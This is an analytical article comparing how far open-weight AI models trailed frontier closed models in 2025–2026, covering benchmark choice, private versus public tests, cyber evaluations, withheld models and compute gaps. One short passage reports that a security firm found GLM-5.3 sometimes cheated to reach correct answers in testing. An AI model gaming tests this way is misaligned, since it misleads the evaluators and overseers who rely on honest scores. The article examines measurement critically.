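| Period in 2026 | Best open-weight model | First frontier model not beaten | Lag on the first day | Lag on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.46) | o3 (147.27) | 260 days | 285 days |
| 27 January to 6 April | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5 (150.00) | 173 days | 242 days |
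| 7 to 19 April | GLM-5.1 (149.94) | GPT-5 (150.00) | 243 days | 255 days |
| 20 April to 28 May | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.45) | 153 days | 191 days |

The lag averages 213 days, or seven months, over the 148 days. That agrees with the check from the score gap, but it's a month longer than Epoch AI's strict estimate. A slightly different set of scores might explain the difference, because this method is very sensitive to small revisions.

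For example, a revision of less than one point cut the measured lag of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 by more than three months. The model came out on 7 April with a score of 149.94, above Kimi K2.5's but 0.06 points below GPT-5's. It was therefore matched to GPT-5, as K2.5 had been, which put it eight months behind at release. In the September edition its score was 150.85, just above GPT-5 Pro's, so the first frontier model it failed to beat was now Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag at release fell to 4.6 months.

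Interpolating helps only a little here. Even with it, the score revision would have reduced GLM-5.1's lag from 8.0 months to 5.7, because the frontier hardly rose between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, so a small difference in score corresponded to two months. On a trend line that rises by 14 points a year, the same revision would change the lag by only about three weeks. When a follower's score falls on a flat stretch of the frontier, an analyst should check how much the lag changes if the score changes by a point.

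Given the strict estimate, the score gap and the hand calculation, six to seven months seems a better summary of the open-weight lag in early 2026 than four. The true lag may be longer still, since Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that leaders hold back some of their strongest models.

### Comparing with earlier estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months. Its note on methods gives a more exact figure, 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

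That study covered January 2023 to October 2025 and averaged the gap over ECI levels, whereas the May study averaged it over days. Epoch AI drew one curve for the best closed models and one for the best open-weight models, then measured the horizontal distance between them at each ECI level. Because every level counted equally, a period in which scores rose quickly had more influence on the result than a slow period of the same length.

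Both studies treated models with nearly equal scores as tied. In the older one, DeepSeek-V2 counted as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. The tie rule also explains why Epoch AI found that the gap briefly closed in 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released that July, counted as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet despite scoring 128 to Claude's 130. GPT-4o, then 71 days old, also scored slightly higher than Llama, so without the tie rule the lag would have been more than two months instead of zero.

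Epoch AI describes the gap in its May study as slightly larger than the one it found in October. The results are too uncertain and the methods too different to show that open-weight developers fell further behind.

In 2024, before the ECI existed, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year. The fall from a year to three or four months reflects changes in the scale and the matching rule as well as in the models. DeepSeek-V2's 14 months are consistent with a long lag early in the period. Measuring how much the lag itself has shrunk would require applying one rule to one scale for the whole period.

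### Lag at release and lag today

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in months for releases from May 2024 to December 2026. It compares models over time on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because the company changes the tests in its Intelligence Index from one version to the next. Raschka counted back from the day each open model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score.

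Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so its lag had grown to 93 days.

Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was further behind. It scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. By 3 December, the lag was 177 days. The best closed model then was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

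Both of K3.1 Pro's lags are correct. The 64-day lag is how long Moonshot took to match a level that a leader had already reached. The 93-day lag is how old the best freely downloadable capability was on 3 December, which is what matters to someone choosing a model that day.

The growth between releases also makes some published estimates look shorter than others. If a follower is equally far behind at each release,

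average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases.

A follower that releases a model every three months, and is four months behind each time, has an average lag of 5.5 months, because the lag grows between releases. When Kimi K2.5 came out, it was 173 days behind the first frontier model it failed to beat. GLM-5.1 replaced it as the best open-weight model 70 days later, and over those 70 days K2.5's lag averaged 208 days. Raschka and yaroslavvb report lags at release, while Epoch AI's May study averages over days, so their results would differ by several weeks even if they used the same scale and matching rule.

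The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. This fits publication on the planned date, 27 July 2026, and a match with GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. Counting from Moonshot's announcement of the model, 11 days earlier, gives 84 days. The weights date is the right one for people who want to run a model on their own computers, but the announcement date is closer to when Moonshot had the capability.

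### How the scale changes the history

Differences between scales are larger than most of these. Raschka and yaroslavvb both count from the first closed model that the follower failed to beat, and the September edition of the ECI has the scores needed to apply that rule to some of the same models:

| Open-weight model | Release | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI | Matching model on the ECI |
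|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months | o1-mini |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 months (Raschka) | 1.1 months | o1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months (yaroslavvb) | 8.5 months | GPT-5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) | 6.9 months | Gemini 3 Pro |

The two models from 2026 were closer to the frontier than the two older ones on the Artificial Analysis indices, but much further from it on the ECI. Open-weight developers therefore appear to be either catching up or falling behind, depending on which measure is used.

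Four models are too few to establish a trend, and DeepSeek-V3 and V4 Pro have the widest and narrowest gaps in yaroslavvb's record. Still, the disagreement is too large to attribute to matching rules. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the ECI result is close to CAISI's estimate of about 8 months, while the Artificial Analysis index result is shorter than even DeepSeek's own estimate of 3 to 6 months.

Some of the difference probably comes from the tests. Version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, which yaroslavvb used for models of all ages, has tests that are hard for current models. Old models score low on them, and yaroslavvb warns that the ranking of the weakest models is noisy, so matches from the early years are less reliable. For recent models, scaling01 suggests that the abilities in the index are highly visible and easy to train for. A follower that focuses on them would rise faster on this index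 than on a broader one.

### Kimi K3 and the forecast for Mythos Preview

Lag estimates can vary a lot even when the same analyst makes them. For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated a lag of about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. He used the same dates and rules for both, so the difference comes from the scales.

The ECI estimate has changed little since scaling01 made it. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for Kimi K3, so he calculated a preliminary one of 155.5 from available benchmark results. In September the score was 157.3. The increase equals about a month and a half of frontier progress, but K3 remained between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and the range stayed at 4.4 to 5.3 months. The interpolated lag fell from 5.3 months to 4.9.

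The two scales also lead to different forecasts. If trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. According to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the Chinese trend line, so it was no sign of faster progress on that scale.

Projecting forward gives an even longer gap. To get his forward lag of 11 months, scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, which the Chinese trend line reaches in March 2027. Trend lines for single companies reach that score sooner. Moonshot's does so on 23 December 2026, with a 90% range from 7 November to 22 February, and Z.ai's on 31 December.

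No follower had reached 161 in the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. Kimi K3 was the closest.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may since have reached at least 161 on the ECI. It scored higher on the Progress Index than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about as capable as Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro's weights came out just under seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. If so, the 11-month forecast was much too long, and Moonshot reached that level three days before the start of the range for its own trend line.

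But Raschka's comparison uses the Progress Index, on which Moonshot has trailed by less than on the ECI. Kimi K3 was 3.1 months behind on the Progress Index and 4.7 months behind on the ECI, counting from the planned publication of its weights. K3.1 Pro could therefore be ahead of Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index and still score below 161 on the ECI.

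## Checking a lag estimate for errors and bias

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier range from about two months to more than eight. Differences in matching rules explain only part of this spread. Most of the rest comes from differences in who chose the tests, which abilities the tests cover, and the conditions under which the models were tested.

The table below lists the estimates for the model's release on 24 April 2026. The two cyber results come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

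| Source | Basis | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, reading DeepSeek's published scores | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek's own judgment, from reasoning tests | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated company network | about 7 months or more |
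| CAISI, from its own tests | Nine tests in five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI's scores | First model not beaten on the ECI | 8.5 months |

### Who chooses the tests

DeepSeek's own lag estimate is more cautious than its scores suggest. *DeepSeek-V4* places the model's reasoning just short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both about two months old, but concludes that it trails by 3 to 6 months. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* lists Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro as the model's equals and calls them roughly half a year old, though by their release dates they were 4.4 to 5.2 months old.

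CAISI gave V4 Pro nine tests and found it about as capable as GPT-5, from August 2025. Four of the nine show where the disagreement comes from:

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | unpublished | 44% | 60% | 78% |
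| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek's published results make V4 Pro look level with Opus 4.6. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro trailed Opus by 5 points on the public software test and 16 on the unpublished one.

The gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 on PortBench is too large to be explained by chance. Their scores have standard errors of 5.4 and 2.6 points, and the gap is more than five times its own standard error. The margin of error on V4 Pro's overall score is also small when converted into time. The frontier rose by roughly 460 points on CAISI's scale in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month, so V4 Pro's margin of 28 points equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests, by comparison, shifts the lag estimate by six months.

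A developer can make its measured lag much shorter by publishing only its best results, even if every score is accurate. Suppose a follower trails by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 months on five tests. Its average lag is 6 months, but if it publishes only its three best results, the average falls to 4. CAISI guarded against this by committing to its list of tests before it saw the results.

There are still two reasons to be wary of CAISI's estimate. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so they can't tell whether its tasks happen to suit American models. When CAISI released the DeepSeek results, it had promised a detailed description of the benchmark but not yet published one. CAISI also belongs to the US government, which has a stake in how American and Chinese models compare, although DeepSeek has the opposite stake.

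Evidence from outside CAISI mostly supports its estimate. V4 Pro trailed by about as much on ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation created, as it did on PortBench. Scores from Epoch AI, a private research group, put the lag at 8.5 months. CAISI also checked that it was running the model properly by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond.

A tester's interests could influence the weight given to each field more than the scores themselves. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 in science and maths but fell behind in the other three fields, so someone who cares mainly about science and maths could reasonably choose weights that give a shorter lag. For general capability, a lag of about 8 months seems best supported, and 2 months is clearly too short.

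The test suite can also change between two reports from the same tester. In July 2026, CAISI matched Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out. That implies a six-month lag for China, down from eight months in April, but some of the apparent gain may come from a change in the tests. The July suite left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests for which CAISI lists both, and GLM-5.2 led by 7 points on the other, a set of hacking challenges.

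Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which implies a lag of two months at most. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

Claims from a single test deserve the most suspicion. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% on the coding test Deep-SWE, against 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judged by that test alone, DeepSeek's lag would be zero. But results can vary widely between tests, even within one field. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding known software flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%, but lost by 54.4% to 78.0% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit such flaws.

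### Tuning to public tests

Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, or fail to remove the benchmark's own questions from the training data. Either way, the score rises more than the model's general ability does, though this is less likely with a private test.

In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks, but by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones.

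The comparison used thresholds, usually one for every 5% of a benchmark's score. For each threshold, the analysts found the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross it, and counted the months between them. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, so each of those thresholds gave a gap of 4.3 months. The full set had about 110 gaps.

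This method tends to give longer lags than finding when the frontier reached the follower's current score. A follower that jumps from 10% to 45% crosses several thresholds at once, including some that the leaders crossed long before. Kimi K2.5 closed a gap of around ten months on ARC-AGI-2 in this way, though it was not ten months behind the frontier overall. The difference between the lags on private and public benchmarks is therefore more informative than either lag alone.

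Tuning is a plausible reason for that difference of about four months, but there are others:

- **Hosting.** Testers often run open-weight models through outside companies that promise not to keep the questions. A faulty setup at one of these companies would lower the model's score, and mainly on private tests.
- **Subject.** All three of the benchmarks classed as reasoning tests were private. Followers may simply be weaker at reasoning.
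- **Exposure.** Some private tests are less private for the leaders. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath questions, and testing a closed model on ARC-AGI means sending the questions to its developer's service. This could raise the leaders' scores.
- **Number of models tested.** The first model to cross a threshold is often a lucky one. If a benchmark's owner tests more closed models than open ones, the leaders get more chances to be lucky.

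Hosting probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights, ran them on its own cloud servers, and still found a much longer lag than DeepSeek's public results suggest. The subject of the tests doesn't explain all of it either, because V4 Pro fell much further behind on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, and both test software engineering.

A lag estimated only from public benchmarks is probably too short, by up to four months. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI has this bias to some extent.

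Models can also inflate their own scores by cheating. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 and found that it sometimes cheated to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). If a tester doesn't notice a follower's model cheating, the follower's lag looks too short. Leading models may cheat too, so the measured lag could be too short or too long.

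One rough check on a lag estimate is to test models on work that nobody designed as a benchmark. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and short research reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, and that open-weight models struggled even with those. This is weak evidence because each model had only one attempt at each task, but it suggests that the gap in real work isn't smaller than the gap on tests.

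### The age of the tests

A benchmark's age also affects the gap it shows. The gap is usually wide at first, because designers write new tests to measure abilities that the leaders have just begun to show, and it disappears once the test is saturated.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use separate benchmarks for each, rejecting a single set of tests for all models. In their account, the gap moves in cycles. A leader opens each era with a new kind of model, then followers work out how it was done and catch up. They find that open-weight models have taken half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before.

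In the 17-benchmark comparison, by contrast, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

Both findings could be right, because they measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long followers take to match the first closed model of an era. By then, the leaders may have released several better ones, so a follower can copy each breakthrough faster than the last and still fall further behind the current frontier. The choice of starting date also matters. The gap rises and falls, and it was narrow in January 2025 because DeepSeek had just matched OpenAI's first reasoning model. Anyone who measures from that month will find that the gap has grown.

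The choice of eras is subjective, and Cloutier and colleagues say they picked benchmarks partly by personal taste and popularity. They were careful about test conditions, though, and ran the open models on the hardware and software people used when the models came out.

### Cyber capability

Cyber capability has more independent lag estimates than any other field, so comparing them is a good way to see how far careful testers disagree. The lag also matters to defenders, who can use the time to prepare.

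UK AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. A technically trained person without much security experience could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 need an expert with ten or more years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other kind used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a long sequence of steps by itself. The main range has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

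At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older. On the range it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The two ends of UK AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months come from these two results, not from a margin of error around a single best estimate.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's results were similarly split. It matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, which implies a lag of five months. But on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the cyber frontier even at release. UK AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges. Also, when a model stalls on a range, testers can't tell whether it lacked the cyber skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

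UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The lag has probably shrunk since then, although the newer estimate of 4 to 7 months rests on two models. Both matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen. The newer estimate is therefore poor evidence of how long followers need to repeat those jumps.

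CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 agrees with the shorter end of the British range. The model matched Opus 4.6 on CAISI's cyber scale, which put it just over four months behind in cyber, compared with six months overall. Followers aren't always further behind in cyber than in other fields.

UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on the cyber scale using only one benchmark, the 41-task ExploitBench, so its score has a wider margin of error than any other model's. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. A discrepancy of this size could account for a lead of two or three points, but not for K3's lead of eight.

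On the 32-step range, K3's lag is shorter when measured by when a model could first finish the task at all than by when it could do so reliably. K3's average result was far below that of the strongest American models, but it finished the whole range in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had finished it in earlier tests, and the best of those did so in six or seven attempts out of ten.

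Epoch AI's estimate is for GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the cyber edition of the ECI. Mantell and Stewart report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 (March 2026), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 165 for Mythos Preview (also April). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Epoch AI's lag estimate of six to seven months and UK AISI's slightly lower one of four to seven use different dates. Epoch AI counted back from mid-October, while UK AISI counted from each model's release. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by 14 August, when the model was between four and five months behind by interpolation, near the short end of UK AISI's range.

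In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic in late September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues say that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived", and name GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3 was still 5 points behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index in October, so by that measure no open-weight model had caught up after more than six months.

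Fasano and colleagues judge catching up by whether GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, the kind of work that made Mythos Preview notable, while Epoch AI judges it by whether GLM-5.3 does equally well across many tests. A policy aimed at one dangerous ability should use the date a follower first gains that ability, even if its overall score is lower. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells a closed model, so its assessment needs the same caution as CAISI's.

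### Budgets, software and effort

The same model can score very differently depending on how testers run it. In the most extreme example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.2% on Apex Shortlist, a set of hard maths problems, when it answered without reasoning first, and 90.2% at maximum effort, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, its score rose only from 82.9% to 87.5%. A lag in maths therefore means little unless the tester states the effort setting of both models.

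Small details in how a test is run can also affect a lag estimate. CAISI ran its maths tests for GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which tells the model how to lay out its answer. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98% on one of these tests, level with the best models. A drop of that size would have put it at 88 to 93%, near GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 92%.

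For long tasks, testers also have to choose the agent software, the program that lets a model use tools and keep working. CAISI uses the same basic agent for every model, which is fair in one sense, but a model may do better with software its developer built for it. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' scores, and CAISI attributes this to differences in prompts, agent software and budgets. Comparing CAISI's score for a follower with a leader's own published score would therefore make the follower's lag look too long.

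A benchmark score can depend on how the results are combined. CAISI reports 79% for GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, while the benchmark's owner, which uses a different method, reports 85%.

Budgets usually limit tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. CAISI counts each output token in full, each new input token at 23%, and every input token, including text the model reads again, at a further 2%. An agent that wrote 200,000 tokens and read 600,000 new ones, but read 20 million in total because it kept going back over its work, would use

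200,000 + 0.23 × 600,000 + 0.02 × 20,000,000 = 738,000 weighted tokens.

That fits within the limit of 1 million for PortBench, but not the limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified.

A small token budget can make a follower's lag look shorter than it is. On UK AISI's range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If the test had stopped there, its measured lag would have been about four months, but with the full budget of 100 million tokens it was almost seven. On the short tasks, each follower still matched the same closed models when UK AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

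Comparing models at equal token budgets also leaves out differences in price. At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. On tasks where repeated attempts help, a lag measured at equal cost would be shorter than one measured at equal tokens.

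Almost any follower looks cheap next to an expensive flagship, so the size of the price advantage depends on which model it is compared with. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, a ratio of about 45. But CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the small GPT-5.4 mini on five tests and more expensive on two.

Testers put different amounts of effort into elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. UK AISI made no special effort for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated their maximum ability as a result, which would make its lag estimates a little too long. Outsiders can adapt an open-weight model for years after its release, so its best performance may come well after the tests.

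### Models the leaders hold back

Every estimate so far dates the frontier by models that the leaders announced or released. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The size of this error depends on how long each side keeps a finished model to itself:

true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a follower finishes an equal model in July and releases it in August. The public lag is five months. The leader held its model for two months and the follower for one, so the true lag is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 months. The public lag understates the true lag whenever leaders hold their models longer than followers do.

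Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used for six weeks before the announcement, is the best-documented case. GLM-5.3 scored just below Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cyber index, so its lag depends on which of these dates marks the frontier:

| First frontier model not beaten | Date | GLM-5.3's lag on 14 August | GLM-5.3's lag on 16 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, public release | 23 April | 3.7 months | 5.8 months |
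| Mythos Preview, announcement | 7 April | 4.2 months | 6.3 months |
| Mythos Preview, internal use | 24 February | 5.6 months | 7.7 months |

Measuring from the internal use of Mythos Preview instead of the public release of GPT-5.5 adds almost two months, about a third of the 5.6-month lag in August.

Even the longest of these lags is uncertain. The February version of Mythos Preview may have been weaker than the one that testers scored later, and OpenAI may have had a model at GPT-5.5's level well before April. Z.ai must also have had GLM-5.3 for some time before announcing it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners. Since followers hold models back too, correcting only the leader's date for this delay makes the lag too long.

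Withholding a model affects the score gap more directly than the lag. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, a gap of about 19 points based on unrounded scores. Including Mythos Preview, which scored 57%, widens the gap to 36 points but doesn't change GLM-5.2's lag.

Changes in how long companies hold models before release can also create a false trend. A follower might always be seven months behind in the laboratory and release its models at once. If the leaders' holding time then grows from one month to three, the public lag falls from six months to four. The follower seems to be catching up, although the gap between the laboratories hasn't changed. This matters now because Axios describes some American companies as slowing their releases over security risks.

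### A checklist for a published figure

| Question | Likely error if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did the tester fix the list of tests before seeing the results? | Too short if the follower chose them, too long if a rival did |
| Do private tests give a similar lag? | Too short, by up to about four months |
| Do the tests cover the ability that matters for the decision? | Months in either direction |
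| Did one tester run both models with the same software, effort and budget? | Either direction |
| Did the tester reproduce some of the follower's published scores? | Too long, if the model was running badly |
| Was the budget large enough for the stronger model to pull ahead? | Too short |
| Does the estimate use internal dates for both sides? | Too short, if leaders hold models longer |
| Does an earlier figure used for comparison rest on the same tests and the same kind of date? | A false trend |

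## Expressing the lag in computing power

Even an accurate lag in months doesn't show how large the leader's advantage is, because AI progresses faster in some years than in others. If better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach an existing capability, a follower's lag in months shrinks even if the follower still has only a tenth of the leader's computing power.

Measuring the gap in both compute and months separates these effects. It also lets an analyst work out how the lag would change if the follower had more or fewer chips.

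### Three different compute gaps

A "tenfold compute gap" may mean a gap between two models' training compute, two companies' budgets, or two models' effective compute.

A training compute gap compares how much compute two developers used to train models of about the same capability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its estimate for OpenAI's o1, which it calls a speculative guess, is 4 × 10²⁵. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek used a tenth as much compute as OpenAI.

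A company's total budget also pays for experiments, failed runs and answering customers' requests, so the budget can grow while training runs shrink. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

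Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods and data:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain over a fixed reference method.

Suppose a leader trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a follower uses 10²⁵ FLOP but has methods three times as efficient. The leader has used 10 times as much physical compute as the follower, but only about 3.3 times as much effective compute. Two equally capable models have the same effective compute by definition, so any gap in their physical compute is due entirely to a difference in efficiency.

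We can convert a score gap into effective compute if we know how much extra compute raises scores. Ho and colleagues estimated this from three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family the same way but with different amounts of compute. Converted to today's ECI scale, their estimates average about 9 points for every tenfold increase in compute and range from 7 to 11 across the families.

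By this conversion, the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 was equivalent to a factor of about 7 in effective compute (range 5 to 16). A six-month lag was equivalent to a factor of about 2 when the frontier rose by 6 points a year, and is equivalent to a factor of almost 6 now that it rises by 14. These figures are rough because none of the Llama models had the reasoning training that current models get.

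The conversion also needs a scale with no maximum. On a test with a maximum score, the score gap eventually closes even if the leader always has ten times the compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this effect to explain why the same compute gap can look permanent on one measure and temporary on another.

### From a compute gap to a lag

Suppose a leader reaches some level of capability with F operations of training compute. The compute needed for that level then falls by a factor of g each year, so after t years it is F / gᵗ. This g is the catch-up rate. A follower that can afford only F / c reaches the level when

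F / gᵗ = F / c, so gᵗ = c, and t = ln c / ln g.

| Follower's training compute | Lag if g = 3 | Lag if g = 10 | Lag if g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times less | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 10 times less | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 100 times less | 50 months | 24 months | 13 months |

The lag is proportional to the logarithm of the compute gap. Cutting a follower's compute from a tenth of the leader's to a hundredth therefore doubles its lag instead of multiplying it by ten.

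In this formula, c compares the compute the leader used for its model with the compute the follower uses when it catches up. It's easy to put in the gap on a single date by mistake. That makes the lag too long, because the follower's compute usually grows while it is catching up. If c is the gap on the day the leader releases its model, and the follower's training compute grows by a factor of s each year, then

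t = ln c / (ln g + ln s).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. At g = 10, a follower whose compute grew that fast would close a tenfold gap in 7 months, compared with 12 months if its compute stayed constant. Training compute at the main open-weight developers has grown much more slowly. DeepSeek used 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5 a year later. At that pace, closing the same gap would take 10 months.

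Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months. For a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, a seven-month lag means that g × s is about 52. That makes g about 52 if the follower's compute doesn't grow, about 36 if it grows as it did from R1 to K2.5, and about 10 if it grows fivefold a year. The observed lag is therefore compatible with very different catch-up rates.

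The ECI allows a rough check that doesn't need a value for g. If a tenfold gap in effective compute corresponds to 9 points, and the frontier gains 14 points a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute should be about eight months behind. The range from the Llama families gives a lag of six to nine months. The observed lags are about what a tenfold gap would produce.

The lag would look much longer if measured by company budgets. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that growth rate, a company that spends a tenth as much as Anthropic is spending what Anthropic spent about 20 months ago.

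*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower six months behind the leader. In the model, a follower that learns nothing from the leader needs half the leader's compute to maintain that lag. Real followers maintain a similar lag with far less compute, so a good deal of their progress probably comes from knowledge that others developed.

### Estimates of the catch-up rate

For several years, the usual value for g was 3. Epoch AI researchers published this estimate in 2024, after fitting a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, which includes the reasoning training behind much of the recent progress.

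Ho and colleagues later tried three methods on newer data. In the main one, they used the Llama families to work out how much of the frontier's rise came from extra compute, and attributed the rest to better methods. They also regressed capability on compute and release date. Finally, they looked for later models that reached the same capability with less compute, and measured how quickly the compute needed fell.

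*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this last method on models from 2023 to 2025, scored on the Artificial Analysis index. For each of a series of score thresholds, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for low training compute. A weighted average of the slopes gives a rate of almost 60× per year, and the median gives 16× per year.

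In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed these estimates and settled on a best guess of 10, counting all training compute, including post-training.

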